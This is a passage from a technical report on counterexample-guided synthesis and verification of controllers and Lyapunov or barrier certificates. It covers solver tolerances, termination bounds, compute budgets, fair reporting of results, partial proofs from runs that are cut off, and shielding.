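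The bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the hardest nine-dimensional plant in the experiments, it exceeds 10⁴¹ when distance is measured as the largest coordinate difference, but the algorithm finished in 207 seconds with a function of 149 pieces.

### Solvers that allow a small error

All these proofs assume that each call to the verifier ends. For formulas that contain the sine function, no exact solver can guarantee this. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore allow a numerical tolerance η, which they write as δ. Their solvers return one of two answers:

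- "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula has no solution;
- "satisfiable up to η", which means that the formula has a solution if its equations and inequalities may each be off by η.

If both are true, the solver may return either.

For example, suppose a verifier checks whether any state from 0 to 1 has a next state above 1, with η = 0.01. For a gain of 0.9, the solver must return "satisfiable up to η" because the state 1 moves to 1.1. For a gain of 2, it must return "unsatisfiable" because every next state is 0. A gain of 1.005 is safe, but it moves the state 1 to 0.995, which is within 0.01 of a violation, so the solver may return either result. If it returns the state 1 as a counterexample, that counterexample is spurious.

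Such a solver can always finish if every variable has known bounds and the functions are computable, and therefore continuous. To check an equation f = 0, it can choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than η/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. It then computes f at every grid point with an error below η/8. If every result is at least η/2 from zero, the equation has no solution. Otherwise, f is within η of zero at some grid point.

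A grid with 1,000 values for each of ten variables has 10³⁰ points, so practical solvers discard whole boxes at a time instead of checking every point. Gao and colleagues show that the problem is still hard in the worst case. It is NP-complete for formulas with exponential and trigonometric functions, and PSPACE-complete when the formulas also include a broad class of differential equations.

### Three tolerances in the right order

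An "unsatisfiable" answer from the verifier proves that the candidate is safe, with no numerical error. But the verifier can also return spurious counterexamples, which may not help the learner. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, avoid these by searching only for violations of a certain size.

Suppose f(θ, x) must not be negative. In the gain example, f could be 1 − (2 − θ)x for states from 0 to 1. The method uses three tolerances:

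- η, the error allowed in the final answer;
- s, the size of violation that the verifier looks for, so it searches for f ≤ −s;
- η′, the error of the solver that carries out this search.

If the solver returns a counterexample, f is at most −s + η′ there. This is a real violation only if η′ is smaller than s. If the solver finds none, f is above −s everywhere, and for this to be within the final tolerance, s must be smaller than η. The required order is therefore

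0 < η′ < s < η

Kong and colleagues use s = 0.99η and η′ = 0.98η. With η = 0.01, every counterexample in the gain example has a next state of at least 1.0001, and if there are no counterexamples, every next state is below 1.0099.

Their procedure also replaces the single candidate with a box of parameters. Real counterexamples shrink the box, and when they no longer shrink it, the procedure splits it in two. The procedure stops when every box is empty or when one is small enough to count as a solution up to η. Spurious counterexamples would not shrink the box, so the procedure could keep splitting and finally report a tiny box that contains no solution even up to η.

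A tolerance weakens the claim, and the small errors it allows can compound in a closed loop. In the gain example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a gain of 0.99, which multiplies the state by 1.01 at every step. A state of 1 then doubles in 70 steps, although each step is within the tolerance.

The remedy is to make the formula stricter than the specification. If the formula requires next states within 0.98, a solution accurate to within 0.01 keeps them within 0.99, which satisfies the original limit. Kong and colleagues similarly required a margin of 0.5 in each Lyapunov inequality for a pendulum, ten times the tolerance, and the solver found a function in 44 seconds. They included no margin for a second system, whose dynamics change over time, so that solution is guaranteed to satisfy the inequalities only to within the tolerance.

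### Completeness relative to a margin

A procedure is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. The loops with a margin or a smallest region have a weaker property called relative completeness, which means they find a solution whenever one exists with enough room for error. The room they need depends on the margin or on ρ.

One can rerun such a loop with smaller and smaller margins. Berger and Sankaranarayanan prove that every polyhedral Lyapunov function meets their stricter conditions for some margins. Repeated runs of their margin-based algorithm will therefore eventually find a function if one exists. Otherwise, every run fails and the repetition never ends.

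Reducing the margin raises the bound on the number of rounds far more for some methods than for others. With ten coefficients and ellipsoid centres, dividing ρ by ten adds about 105 rounds to the bound. In the nine-dimensional example, dividing the minimum distance between counterexamples by ten multiplies the bound by about 10⁸.

Some solutions have no room for error. If a motor allowed gains only up to 1, then 1 would be the only safe gain. A learner that requires a margin, however small, would find that gain only by luck.

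### How far neural certificates meet the conditions

A neural network's output is generally not linear in its parameters, and the parameters that meet a requirement need not form a convex region. Consider a network that outputs ReLU(ax) + ReLU(bx) and must output at least |x|/2 for every x in [−1, 1]. The parameters (a, b) = (1, −1) work, and so do (−1, 1), because swapping the two neurons does not change the output. Their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs zero and fails. A counterexample at (0, 0) does not determine which half of the parameter space the learner should discard.

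If training adjusts only the weights of the last layer, the output is linear in those weights and the cutting-plane bound applies again. With 1,000 such weights and the same ratio Δ/ρ as before, Zhou's factor gives about 60,000 rounds. Each round requires computing a new ellipsoid. In one established method, the work for this step grows with the number of constraints to the power 3.5, so twice as many constraints take about 11 times as long. The fixed layers might also exclude every valid certificate.

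The margin argument can apply to whole networks only under two further conditions. First, for every network the learner might propose, the quantity the verifier checks must change by at most L times the largest change in any state coordinate. Second, the learner must reach a margin M at every state on its list. Any two counterexamples then differ by more than M/L in at least one coordinate. With six state variables between −1 and 1 and M/L = 0.01, the loop can still produce 200⁶ counterexamples, or 64 trillion, before it stops.

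The learner's condition is harder to meet because gradient training may never satisfy the whole list of counterexamples. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) ties the learner's margin to the verifier's requirement, but this does not guarantee that training reaches the margin.

Box splitting works best with few parameters, because each additional one can double the number of boxes. Kong and colleagues searched for three coefficients, whereas a network can have thousands of parameters. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates. These models do not try candidates in order of complexity, so the proof for Occam learners does not cover them.

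The repair method of Kresse and colleagues (2026) terminates, but it uses a finite class of controllers rather than neural networks. Other methods, such as those in *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) and *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), rely on a stopping rule instead.

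## How budgets are set and enforced

A run usually needs several limits at once, because no single limit catches every way in which a loop can get stuck.

### What each limit counts

The simplest budget is a limit on the number of rounds. It would stop the endless run towards a gain of 1, and it doesn't depend on the computer's speed. But it can't stop a round that never finishes.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock. A wall-clock limit covers everything the loop does, but the outcome then depends on the machine. Curcio and colleagues ran SMC-ES on the same simulated task with different numbers of processor cores:

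| Cores | Hours | Cores × hours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.05 | 518 |
| 256 | 2.41 | 617 |
| 512 | 1.36 | 696 |
| 1,024 | 1.02 | 1,044 |

A two-hour limit would have stopped the run on 256 cores but not the one on 512. The total computation also doubled between the first row and the last, because the machines spent more of their time exchanging network parameters.

A time limit on each solver call keeps one hard query from using up the whole budget. But if the verifier needs eleven minutes to check a candidate and the limit is ten, the call ends without an answer. The learner may then propose a similar candidate that also times out after ten minutes.

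Deterministic solver effort is a count of the solver's steps, such as the boxes it examines. The SMT solver Z3 can limit its effort this way. The same version of a solver with the same settings should stop at the same point on any computer, so other people can reproduce the result. But the steps take different amounts of time. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, one verifier checked a certificate with 121 boxes in 0.116 seconds, while another took 3.19 seconds to check the same certificate on a grid of points. A limit on boxes is therefore a poor guide to running time, and it can't be converted directly into a limit on grid points.

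A memory limit stops a solver before it uses up the machine's memory. Verifiers that split boxes need one because they may have to store every box they have not yet settled. But a program can also run forever in little memory, so it needs a time limit as well.

Limiting the number of simulations makes sense when they use most of the computation. But a simulation may end early because the robot falls or run for every permitted step, so the same number of simulations can take longer as the policies improve.

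Patience is a limit on the number of steps without improvement. It keeps a stuck learner from wasting time, but it may end a run just before a late improvement. It would never stop the run towards a gain of 1, because the gain gets closer to 1 in every round. Requiring a minimum improvement would stop that run, but it could also stop a learner that was approaching a safe policy in small steps.

### Stopping a call that hangs

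A loop often checks its budget only at the start of each round. If the verifier never returns, as can happen when it splits boxes for a gain of 1, the program never reaches the next check. A verifier call that does end can still overrun the budget. If a six-hour call starts one minute before a 24-hour limit, the run lasts almost 30 hours.

Running the verifier as a separate process lets the operating system end it even if it does not respond. A supervising program starts the verifier and waits until it returns a result or the deadline passes. At the deadline, the supervisor signals the verifier to stop, allows it a few seconds to save its work, and then has the operating system end it by force. On Linux, a program can ignore the first signal but not the forced termination. The deadline for each call should be the shorter of the per-call limit and the time left in the whole budget.

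A timer inside the same program is less reliable. Python, for example, responds to a timer signal only between its own instructions, so if it has called a solver written in C, it may not respond until the solver returns.

A solver may also start helper processes, which can keep running after the supervisor ends the solver. Linux can place the solver and its helpers in one control group with a shared memory limit, and the supervisor can then end the whole group. Ending a process destroys whatever it held in memory, so the loop should write its candidates and counterexamples to disk after every round.

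SMC-ES checks its outer budget at the start of each round. Its learner, verifier and simulations each have their own limits, so the run can exceed the budget by at most one round unless the simulator hangs. It therefore depends less on a supervisor than many loops do.

### How SMC-ES searches for a policy

Curcio and his co-authors tested SMC-ES on neural networks that control simulated robots. A policy earns a reward at every step, for example for moving forward, and it must never violate the safety constraints. The algorithm looks for a safe policy with the highest guaranteed total reward:

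1. Draw random scenarios and use a clustering method to choose a few representative ones for the list.
2. Have the learner search for a policy that is safe in every listed scenario and whose lowest reward on the list is as high as possible.
3. If the learner finds no safe policy, stop.
4. Have the verifier test the policy and its promised reward on new random scenarios.
5. If none of them fails, return the policy. Otherwise add failures to the list and go back to step 2, provided the budget has not run out.

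At the start of each iteration, the learner simulates its current policy in every listed scenario. If the policy is safe in all of them and its lowest reward is the best so far, the learner saves it.

The learner then tries small random changes to the parameters in pairs. If one change raises a parameter by 0.01, the other lowers it by 0.01. Each change gets a score that combines reward with a penalty for violations, and the algorithm adjusts that penalty during the search. The difference between the two scores indicates which way to move the parameters.

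The learner simulates the changed policies in the worst scenarios, which are those with the most adverse combinations of low reward and large violations. With 200 changed policies and ten such scenarios, one iteration would need 2,000 simulations, plus one for each scenario on the full list.

### Limits inside limits

The outer budget covers the whole run. Within a round, the learner stops when it reaches its maximum number of iterations or its patience limit, and it returns the best safe policy it has saved. If it has saved none, the whole run ends, so setting the patience limit too low can leave much of the outer budget unused.

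The algorithm also limits how many counterexamples it keeps from each verification. Each one adds a simulation to every later iteration, so keeping many slows the learner. With the limit, though, the algorithm may discard a failure unlike any it keeps.

The learner can also stop early, once it reaches a target reward. Suppose the first policy earns at least 10,000 in every listed scenario, and the tolerance is 2 per cent. The verifier then tests whether the policy is safe and earns at least 9,800 in new scenarios. If the policy fails, the learner runs again on the longer list and stops as soon as it reaches 9,800. This saves computation, but the final guaranteed reward may be lower than what the learner could have reached with the rest of the budget.

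The later calls also make smaller changes to the parameters. They score each changed policy by its worst result in the selected scenarios, whereas the first call uses the average.

Training starts with a low limit on simulation length and raises it as the policies improve, so that processors spend less time waiting for the longest simulation to finish.

Curcio and colleagues do not report values for the outer budget, the maximum number of iterations, the patience or the number of counterexamples kept. They promise to publish all settings with the code once the paper is accepted. Without these values, readers cannot tell how close the successful runs came to their limits.

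### What the SMC-ES runs achieved and cost

The experiments run 24 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare learned controllers. In six standard tasks, a robot can fall or reach some other unsafe state. Six more impose a speed limit, which conflicts with the reward for moving fast. The other 12 are copies of these with random noise added to the sensor readings and actions.

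SMC-ES found a verified policy for all 24 tasks. The verifier set both ε and δ to 1 per cent, and each policy had to pass well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row. For the four standard tasks on which the paper compares SMC-ES with other methods, the results and costs were:

| Task | Verified minimum reward | Best average reward of another method | Hours in parallel | Estimated hours on one processor |
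|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | 16.62 | 10,911 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 | 8.67 | 5,754 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 | 8.10 | 3,205 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 | 7.47 | 2,891 |

The Humanoid result is impressive because 12,240 is a lower bound that holds for nearly all scenarios, while the figures for the other methods are averages, typically over five to ten random seeds. With noise, the verified bound for Humanoid fell to 10,978. On Ant, four of the other methods had averages above the SMC-ES bound.

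On a single processor, the Humanoid simulations would have taken about 15 months. This estimate multiplies the number of simulations in each iteration by their average duration. Using up to 1,000 processors reduced the time to 16.62 hours, a speed-up of about 660 times. Four of the other methods take roughly 5 to 20 hours on Humanoid with one graphics processor, so comparing wall-clock times alone would hide most of the difference in resources.

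The extra computation produced a guarantee that most ordinary policies lack. The researchers ran the same statistical test, for safety only, on 25 published policies for these four tasks. Six passed, none of them for Humanoid.

### Stopping after fixed rounds or slow progress

An older method, from *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), used simpler limits. It trains policies that see only part of the state. A recurrent network proposes a policy, and a verifier calculates the probability that it meets the specification. If this probability is too low, the verifier identifies critical states. Solving a small optimisation problem improves the actions there, and the network trains on new examples that start from those states. The loop stops when the policy meets the specification, after a set number of rounds,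 or when the latest round improved the result by less than a chosen amount.

In their experiments, Carr and colleagues ran exactly ten rounds on every problem, with limits of 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). In one problem, a robot had to cross a grid without hitting a moving obstacle. On a 4 × 4 grid, the established tool PRISM-POMDP took 1,035 seconds to find a policy that succeeded with probability 0.93, while the neural method took 23 seconds to find one that succeeded with probability 0.82. PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on the 5 × 5 grid. The neural method handled a 30 × 30 grid, with about four million states, in seven hours but ran out of time at 40 × 40.

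After ten rounds on the 10 × 10 grid, a policy with four memory states succeeded with probability 0.85, but one with eight reached only 0.81. Extra memory should not make the best possible policy worse, so the larger policy may have needed more rounds. Chance may also have affected the result, because the method uses the first policy that the network predicts.

The contraction-metric method of November 2026 gives its budgets in much more detail. It trains certificates for a fixed system, not a controller. In its main study, each run could retrain at most 12 times, with up to 500 optimisation steps each time. Each row below covers 20 runs:

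| Verifier's grid | Learner's margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | fixed | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 × 121 | tied to the verifier's | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | tied to the verifier's | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Twelve rounds were more than enough on the fine grid, where the successful runs needed a median of two. On the coarse grid, more rounds would probably not have helped. In the stalled runs, the verifier required a larger margin than the learner did, and in the diverging runs, the required margin grew faster than the learner could meet it. Labels such as "diverged" describe only what happened within the budget. "Diverged" means that one of the verifier's bounds grew to more than 100 times its initial value.

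In a three-dimensional study, the method also stops if the training loss is zero and retraining leaves the parameters unchanged. This rule is more selective than a patience rule because it ends only runs whose next round would probably repeat the last one.

### Proved bounds and pilot runs

Some loops have a proved bound on the number of rounds, which can serve as the limit. The bound for the cart in the previous section is 526 rounds, so at one minute or less per round, the run would take less than nine hours. No formula can give such a bound for every case of an undecidable problem.

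Some proved bounds are too large to use. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* proves that, under certain conditions, the loop needs at most one round for each point on the verifier's grid. For the 2,001 × 2,001 grid, the bound is about four million rounds, but the experiments allowed 12. One condition is that the learner always satisfies its whole list, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

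Engineers can make pilot runs on a few problems and choose a time limit that lets most of the successful runs finish. The pilot runs need a generous limit too. If engineers stop them after ten minutes and the successful ones take between one and nine, a nine-minute limit may still be too short, because some of the stopped runs might have succeeded after eleven.

The box limit in the three-dimensional study may have been too low. The verifier could examine up to 12,000 boxes per call. Of the 20 runs, 11 succeeded, using a median of about 10,230 boxes, and the other nine reached the limit. Since the successful runs came so close to the limit, a higher one might have let some of the nine succeed.

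### An assumed success rate

If every attempt has the same chance of success, a limit on the number of attempts can be calculated from that chance. Suppose a learner for the example plant picks gains at random between 0 and 4. Half of these gains are safe, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. Seven failures in a row have a probability of 0.5⁷, or 0.8 per cent, so a learner limited to seven attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

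In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to loops in which a language model writes software and a verifier checks it. Their model of the loop has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the result with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability, and a failed stage starts again. They call this probability δ, but this report uses p to avoid confusion with the confidence parameter.

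Let m be the average number of attempts for one stage. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the stage starts over. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. Four stages need 4/p attempts on average, which is 8 if p is 0.5.

The average is too low for a limit. With p = 0.5, a limit of eight attempts would cut off 36 per cent of runs, while a limit of 17 would cut off fewer than 1 per cent. The paper's simulations show how the two numbers change with p:

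| p | Average, 4/p | Attempts within which 99 per cent of runs finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 |

The paper's formula for the probability that a run needs more than k attempts should not be used to set a limit. It multiplies (1 − p)ᵏ by a constant, which leaves out the growing number of ways to spread up to three successes over k attempts. With p = 0.5, the constant is at most 8, so the formula gives a probability below 1 per cent of needing more than ten attempts, whereas the correct figure is 17 per cent.

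Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials that agree closely with 4/p. A computer generated these trials in a tenth of a second by drawing random numbers from the paper's own model, so they confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about language models. The paper lists tests with real language models as future work.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In the run towards a gain of 1, the chance is zero in every round, so no limit is long enough. An average success rate can hide such cases. If a language model solves half of all problems at the first attempt and never solves the others, its measured success rate is 0.5. The formula then predicts that almost every run will eventually succeed, but half never will.

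*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write contracts stating what each function in a C program requires and guarantees, and a verifier to check them. The loop has two stages of up to five rounds each. If the first stage stops making progress, the loop removes clauses from the failing contracts before moving to the second. It records time-outs separately from counterexamples, because a time-out is not evidence that a contract is wrong.

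CONVER succeeded on 82 to 96 per cent of 45 simple programs, depending on the language model, and 93 to 95 per cent of the successes needed only one round. The first round therefore succeeded on at least 76 per cent of the programs. If every round on every program had this chance of success, fewer than one program in a million would fail ten rounds in a row, but between two and eight of the 45 failed. Some programs are evidently much harder for the loop than others, so a single value of p cannot describe them all.

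### Dividing the budget

A budget also has to cover several activities, and their order can affect the total time. Suppose a falsifier takes one second per candidate and catches nine out of ten unsafe ones, while the verifier takes 100 seconds per candidate. For ten unsafe candidates followed by a safe one, checking everything with the verifier takes 1,100 seconds. Running the falsifier first takes 11 seconds, and the verifier then needs 200 seconds to check the safe candidate and the one unsafe candidate the falsifier missed. The total falls to 211 seconds, and the final candidate still gets a full verification.

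Whether faster training or faster verification would save more time depends on the problem. In the contraction-metric experiments with polynomial certificates, training and verification each took about half a second per round. With neural certificates and a finer grid, training took 1.4 seconds per round and verification took 11.3, so faster training would have saved little time.

More training can reduce the number of verifications. In SMC-ES, the noisy tasks needed more learner iterations but fewer calls to the verifier. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which makes policies robust with fewer scenarios on the list.

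The loop should also reserve enough time for a final verification. Otherwise the learner may use up the budget and leave its last candidate unchecked. If the verifier may take an hour, the learner should stop at least an hour before the end.

Several short runs can use time better than one long run. The tool FOSSIL, for example, succeeded in eight of ten runs on the eight-dimensional system. If each new run has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that three independent runs all fail is less than 1 per cent.

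### Budgets and failures in published comparisons

Researchers can make a method look better by choosing the budget after seeing the results. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* addresses this problem openly. It compares three ways of training a certificate on a model of two connected electrical generators, with 20 runs per method on each of three regions. The verifier could examine up to 8,191 boxes per call.

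| Method | Small region | Middle region | Large region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Same loss, fixed training points | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Different loss, fixed training points | 18 | 0 | 0 |

After seeing preliminary results, the author rechecked every final candidate from all three methods with a larger budget of up to 65,535 boxes each. The counterexample loop gained two successes in the middle region, and the other methods gained none. The author labeled this check exploratory and reported it separately. If the new counts had replaced the original ones, readers would have seen a two-to-zero lead in the middle region without knowing that the author chose the larger limit after seeing preliminary results.

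The author also found by hand a constant matrix that works as a certificate for the small region, so the 20 successes there do not show that the problem needs a neural network.

Leaving out failures can also distort a comparison. Suppose method A solves ten problems in ten seconds each and times out on five others. Method B solves the same ten just as quickly, and the other five in 500 seconds each. The average time for solved problems is 10 seconds for A and 173 seconds for B, although B did at least as well on every problem. The generator study avoids this by including failed runs in its median times. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives all tools the same time limit on each problem, and a tool that times out on a problem scores nothing for that problem.

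Unreported attempts cause a similar difficulty. A method that succeeds in 10 per cent of runs has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and reporting only the successful run would make it look reliable. The SMC-ES paper gives one verified result per task and does not state how many runs came before it. The method's success on all 24 tasks shows that it can find verified policies, but not how often a new run would succeed.

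The text of Pirzada and colleagues' paper calls a run inconclusive if it uses up all ten rounds, but their pseudocode returns "falsified" for such a run. Someone who saw only that output might conclude that the program had a bug, when the loop had run out of rounds.

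## What a run has proved when it is cut off

A run that reaches its budget without a verified policy still leaves results behind, and some of them are proofs.

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Genuine counterexample | The candidate breaks the specification, whatever later rounds find |
| Candidate verified in an earlier round | The candidate meets the specification |
| Region or number of steps already checked | The guarantee covers that region or those steps, for that candidate only |
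| Latest candidate, not yet verified | It works in the scenarios tried so far |
| "No solution found" | Nothing about whether a solution exists, unless the learner searched exhaustively |

### Counterexamples and earlier successes

Counterexamples can narrow down where a solution must lie. In the endless run towards a gain of 1, the fifth counterexample was the state 0.9875, which only gains between about 0.987 and 3.013 keep inside the interval. If the budget runs out there, the run has proved that every safe gain lies in this range, but not that a safe gain exists. With a neural network, nobody can work out such a range from the counterexamples, but they can still serve as the starting list for the next run.

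A verified candidate stays verified as long as the plant and the specification stay the same, so a loop can keep looking for a better candidate after its first success. Suppose the verifier accepts a gain of 2, but the engineer wants a smaller one that uses less force. The loop tries 1.3, which passes, and then 0.9, which fails from x = 1. If time runs out now, the loop returns 1.3. The engineer also knows that the smallest safe gain is above 0.9, because every smaller gain also fails from x = 1.

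*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a verifier that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case probability that a given policy ever reaches an unsafe state, and tightens both as it runs. The verifier finished 16 of 32 problems within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. On five others it ended with an interval narrower than 0.3. In one block-stacking task the interval was 0.41 to 0.65, which is enough to reject the policy if the engineer tolerates a probability of at most 0.3. On ten problems the verifier had shown only that the probability was at least 0.1.

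### Regions and steps already checked

Suppose a verifier has shown that a gain of 0.99 keeps every start between −0.9 and 0.9 inside [−1, 1] for ten steps. Each step enlarges the state by 1 per cent, so a start at 0.9 reaches 0.994 after ten steps and 1.004 after eleven. The proof is enough for a task that lasts ten steps, but it does not show that an eleventh step would be safe.

When the learner changes the candidate, the verifier has to repeat every check that depends on the change. Suppose the candidate is a policy with a Lyapunov function, and the learner changes only the policy. The verifier must prove again that the function decreases, since that depends on the policy, but the proof that the function is positive still holds.

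The share of the region already proved is a poor predictor of the final answer. The May 2026 *Hyperlyve* paper compares its tool with alpha-beta-CROWN, the box-splitting verifier, on neural Lyapunov functions for two coupled oscillators. After two hours, alpha-beta-CROWN had proved that one candidate was positive everywhere and that it decreased in seven of eight parts of the region. In the eighth, it had examined 136 million pieces without reaching an answer. But the candidate was invalid, and Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds.

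On a larger candidate, alpha-beta-CROWN had proved nothing after two hours, but Hyperlyve accepted the candidate after 1,519 seconds. This acceptance is less certain than the three counterexamples, because Hyperlyve looked for the worst state with a numerical optimiser that is guaranteed to find it only as the number of samples grows without limit. The November version of *Hyperlyve* uses guaranteed bounds instead. It took seconds to check valid functions on which two other verifiers used up a full hour.

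### "Not found" and "does not exist"

When SMC-ES reports "no solution found", a safe policy may still exist, but an engineer should find out whether the learner failed or the outer budget ran out. If the learner failed, more patience or a different random start may help. If the outer budget ran out, the learner had found a policy that was safe in every scenario on its list, and the verifier had then found new failures. A second run could start from that policy and the longer list, but Curcio and colleagues' published algorithm returns neither.

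SMC-ES's statistical guarantee tolerates some failures. An exhaustive learner could therefore find that no controller works for every counterexample on its list without proving that no controller meets the guarantee. If a motor allows gains only up to 0.96, for example, every allowed gain fails from x = 1. But a gain of 0.96 fails from less than 4 per cent of uniformly distributed starts, so it is acceptable if ε is 5 per cent.

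The cutting-plane method of Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan can prove a kind of impossibility, because its learner keeps track of all the coefficients that fit the list. What the run proves depends on why it stopped:

- If no coefficients remain, no function in the class is compatible with the demonstrator. A compatible function is positive and decreases under the demonstrator's own actions, at every state except the resting point.
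- If the remaining set is too small, a function that needs very precise coefficients may still exist.
- If time has run out, the run has ruled out only the coefficients it has already cut away.

Even if the set is empty, the class may still contain a control Lyapunov function that needs different actions from the demonstrator's. In the example plant, suppose the class is V(x) = cx², with c between −100 and 100, and a faulty demonstrator always applies u = −3.5x. The learner starts at c = 0, and the verifier finds that V is not positive at x = 1. The demonstrator's action there leads to the state −1.5. The coefficient must now satisfy c > 0 and 2.25c < c, which is impossible, so the set is empty after one round. Yet x² is a control Lyapunov function for this plant, since the action −2x sends every state to 0.

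### A proof with a condition attached

A program verifier that runs out of time usually reports nothing, even if it has checked most of the program. For ordinary software, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues addressed this in *Conditional Model Checking* (2011). Their verifier reports a condition and guarantees that the program meets its specification as long as it stays in states that satisfy that condition. If the proof is complete, the condition is "true".

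One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first branch counts to a million in a loop and then asserts that the counter has reached a million. The second multiplies two variables, whose values are 5 and 6, and asserts that the product is at least 5. A verifier that uses linear inequalities proves the first assertion easily but cannot handle the multiplication. It therefore reports that the program is safe provided the product is at least 5.

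A verifier that tracks the actual values of the variables has the opposite problem. It can compute 5 × 6 immediately, but it would have to go through the loop a million times. Given the condition from the first verifier, it only has to check the multiplication. Together, the two verifiers prove the whole program, which neither can do alone.

A verifier cannot write such a report if the operating system ends it by force. Beyer and colleagues therefore add soft limits, at which the verifier stops itself and excludes from the proof every state it has not finished exploring. They also limit individual operations. When one formula takes too long, the verifier excludes that part of the program and continues with the rest.

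A verifier that splits a controller's region into pieces produces a condition of this kind almost automatically, namely that the state must lie in one of the proved pieces. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and splits each unsettled piece along its longest edge. Its verifier completely verified six neural barrier functions, in times from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes. The easiest took 1,432 pieces and the hardest about three million. If the budget had stopped the longest run halfway, the proofs for the pieces already settled would still have been valid.

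A run that is cut off can also limit how far the condition could fail on the pieces left unproved. The verifier in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) computes a lower bound on the quantity that must not become negative, and splits only the boxes where this bound is below zero. If it reaches its maximum depth with a bound of −0.001, it has proved that any violation is at most 0.001.

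### Why 97 per cent may not be enough

In the example plant with a gain of 0.97, each step multiplies the state by 1.03. A verifier divides [−1, 1] into 200 equal boxes and checks whether the next state from each box stays in [−1, 1]. When its time runs out, it has proved this for the 194 boxes between −0.97 and 0.97, which make up 97 per cent of the region.

A closed loop that starts at 0.5 begins well inside the proved part of the region. The state reaches 0.958 after 22 steps, 0.987 after 23, which is in an unproved box, and 1.016 after 24, which is outside the region. Every other start except 0 also leaves the region eventually, and starts closer to 0 take longer. The verifier has proved 97 per cent of the region safe for one step, but only the point 0 is safe for all time.

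With a gain of 1.2, each step multiplies the state by 0.8. Suppose the verifier again stops with the same 194 boxes proved. The next state from any of these boxes lies between −0.776 and 0.776, which is inside the proved part. The loop therefore never enters the six unchecked boxes from the proved part, so the proved part is an invariant and every start in it is safe forever.

An engineer can search any list of proved boxes for an invariant by repeatedly deleting every box from which the next state might land outside the list, until no such box remains. The search always ends because the list is finite. With a gain of 1.2 it deletes nothing, while with a gain of 0.97 it deletes the boxes beyond ±0.94, then those beyond ±0.91, and so on until the list is empty. If some boxes remain, the guarantee covers only starting states in those boxes.

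With a Lyapunov function, the position of the unproved boxes can matter more than their size. Suppose V = x² + y², and the verifier has to prove that V decreases in the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. If all the unproved boxes lie in the corners, more than 1 from the centre, V decreases throughout the disc of radius 1, so a state that starts in that disc can never leave it. The disc covers 79 per cent of the square. If the only unproved box is tiny but lies 0.3 from the centre, the same argument works only for discs that do not reach the box, and the largest of these covers about 7 per cent of the square.

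Vertovec and colleagues found that their verifier had to split the region most finely where the barrier function or its condition was close to zero. The function is zero on the edge of the certified set, so the pieces still unproved when a run is cut off may lie where the state could leave that set.

Switching to a smaller set does not always help. In these experiments, the condition allows the barrier value B to fall at a rate of up to B per unit of time. Suppose B is below 0.1 in every unproved piece. A state that starts at B = 1 may still fall to 0.1, although this takes at least ln 10 (about 2.3) units of time. The partial proof then guarantees safety only for that long. It also assumes that the controller chooses suitable actions, because a control barrier function shows only that such actions exist.

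### Running an unfinished policy behind a shield

An engineer may still want to use an unfinished policy, perhaps because it is faster than any verified one. The engineer can then add a shield, a program that checks each action before the plant carries it out. If the action could take the plant out of a known invariant, the shield replaces it with the action of a verified backup controller.

Suppose the policy in the example plant has a gain of 0.97 and the backup has a gain of 2, so the whole interval [−1, 1] is invariant under the backup. If the state starts at 0.5, the policy runs for 23 steps without intervention. The state is then 0.987, and the policy's next action would take it to 1.016, outside the interval, so the shield applies the backup's action and the state goes to 0.

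From the 194 proved boxes, 97 per cent of the total, the policy cannot leave the interval in one step, so the shield has to act only in the other six. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this approach with neural networks. A verifier first separates the safe regions from those that may be unsafe, and the shield switches on only in the latter. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced the computation needed for shielding, and the safety guarantee still covered every input.

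In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) derive the backup from the neural network. They fit a much simpler program to the network's actions and use a counterexample loop to make that program safe. To keep a pendulum upright, the program computes the action as −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity.

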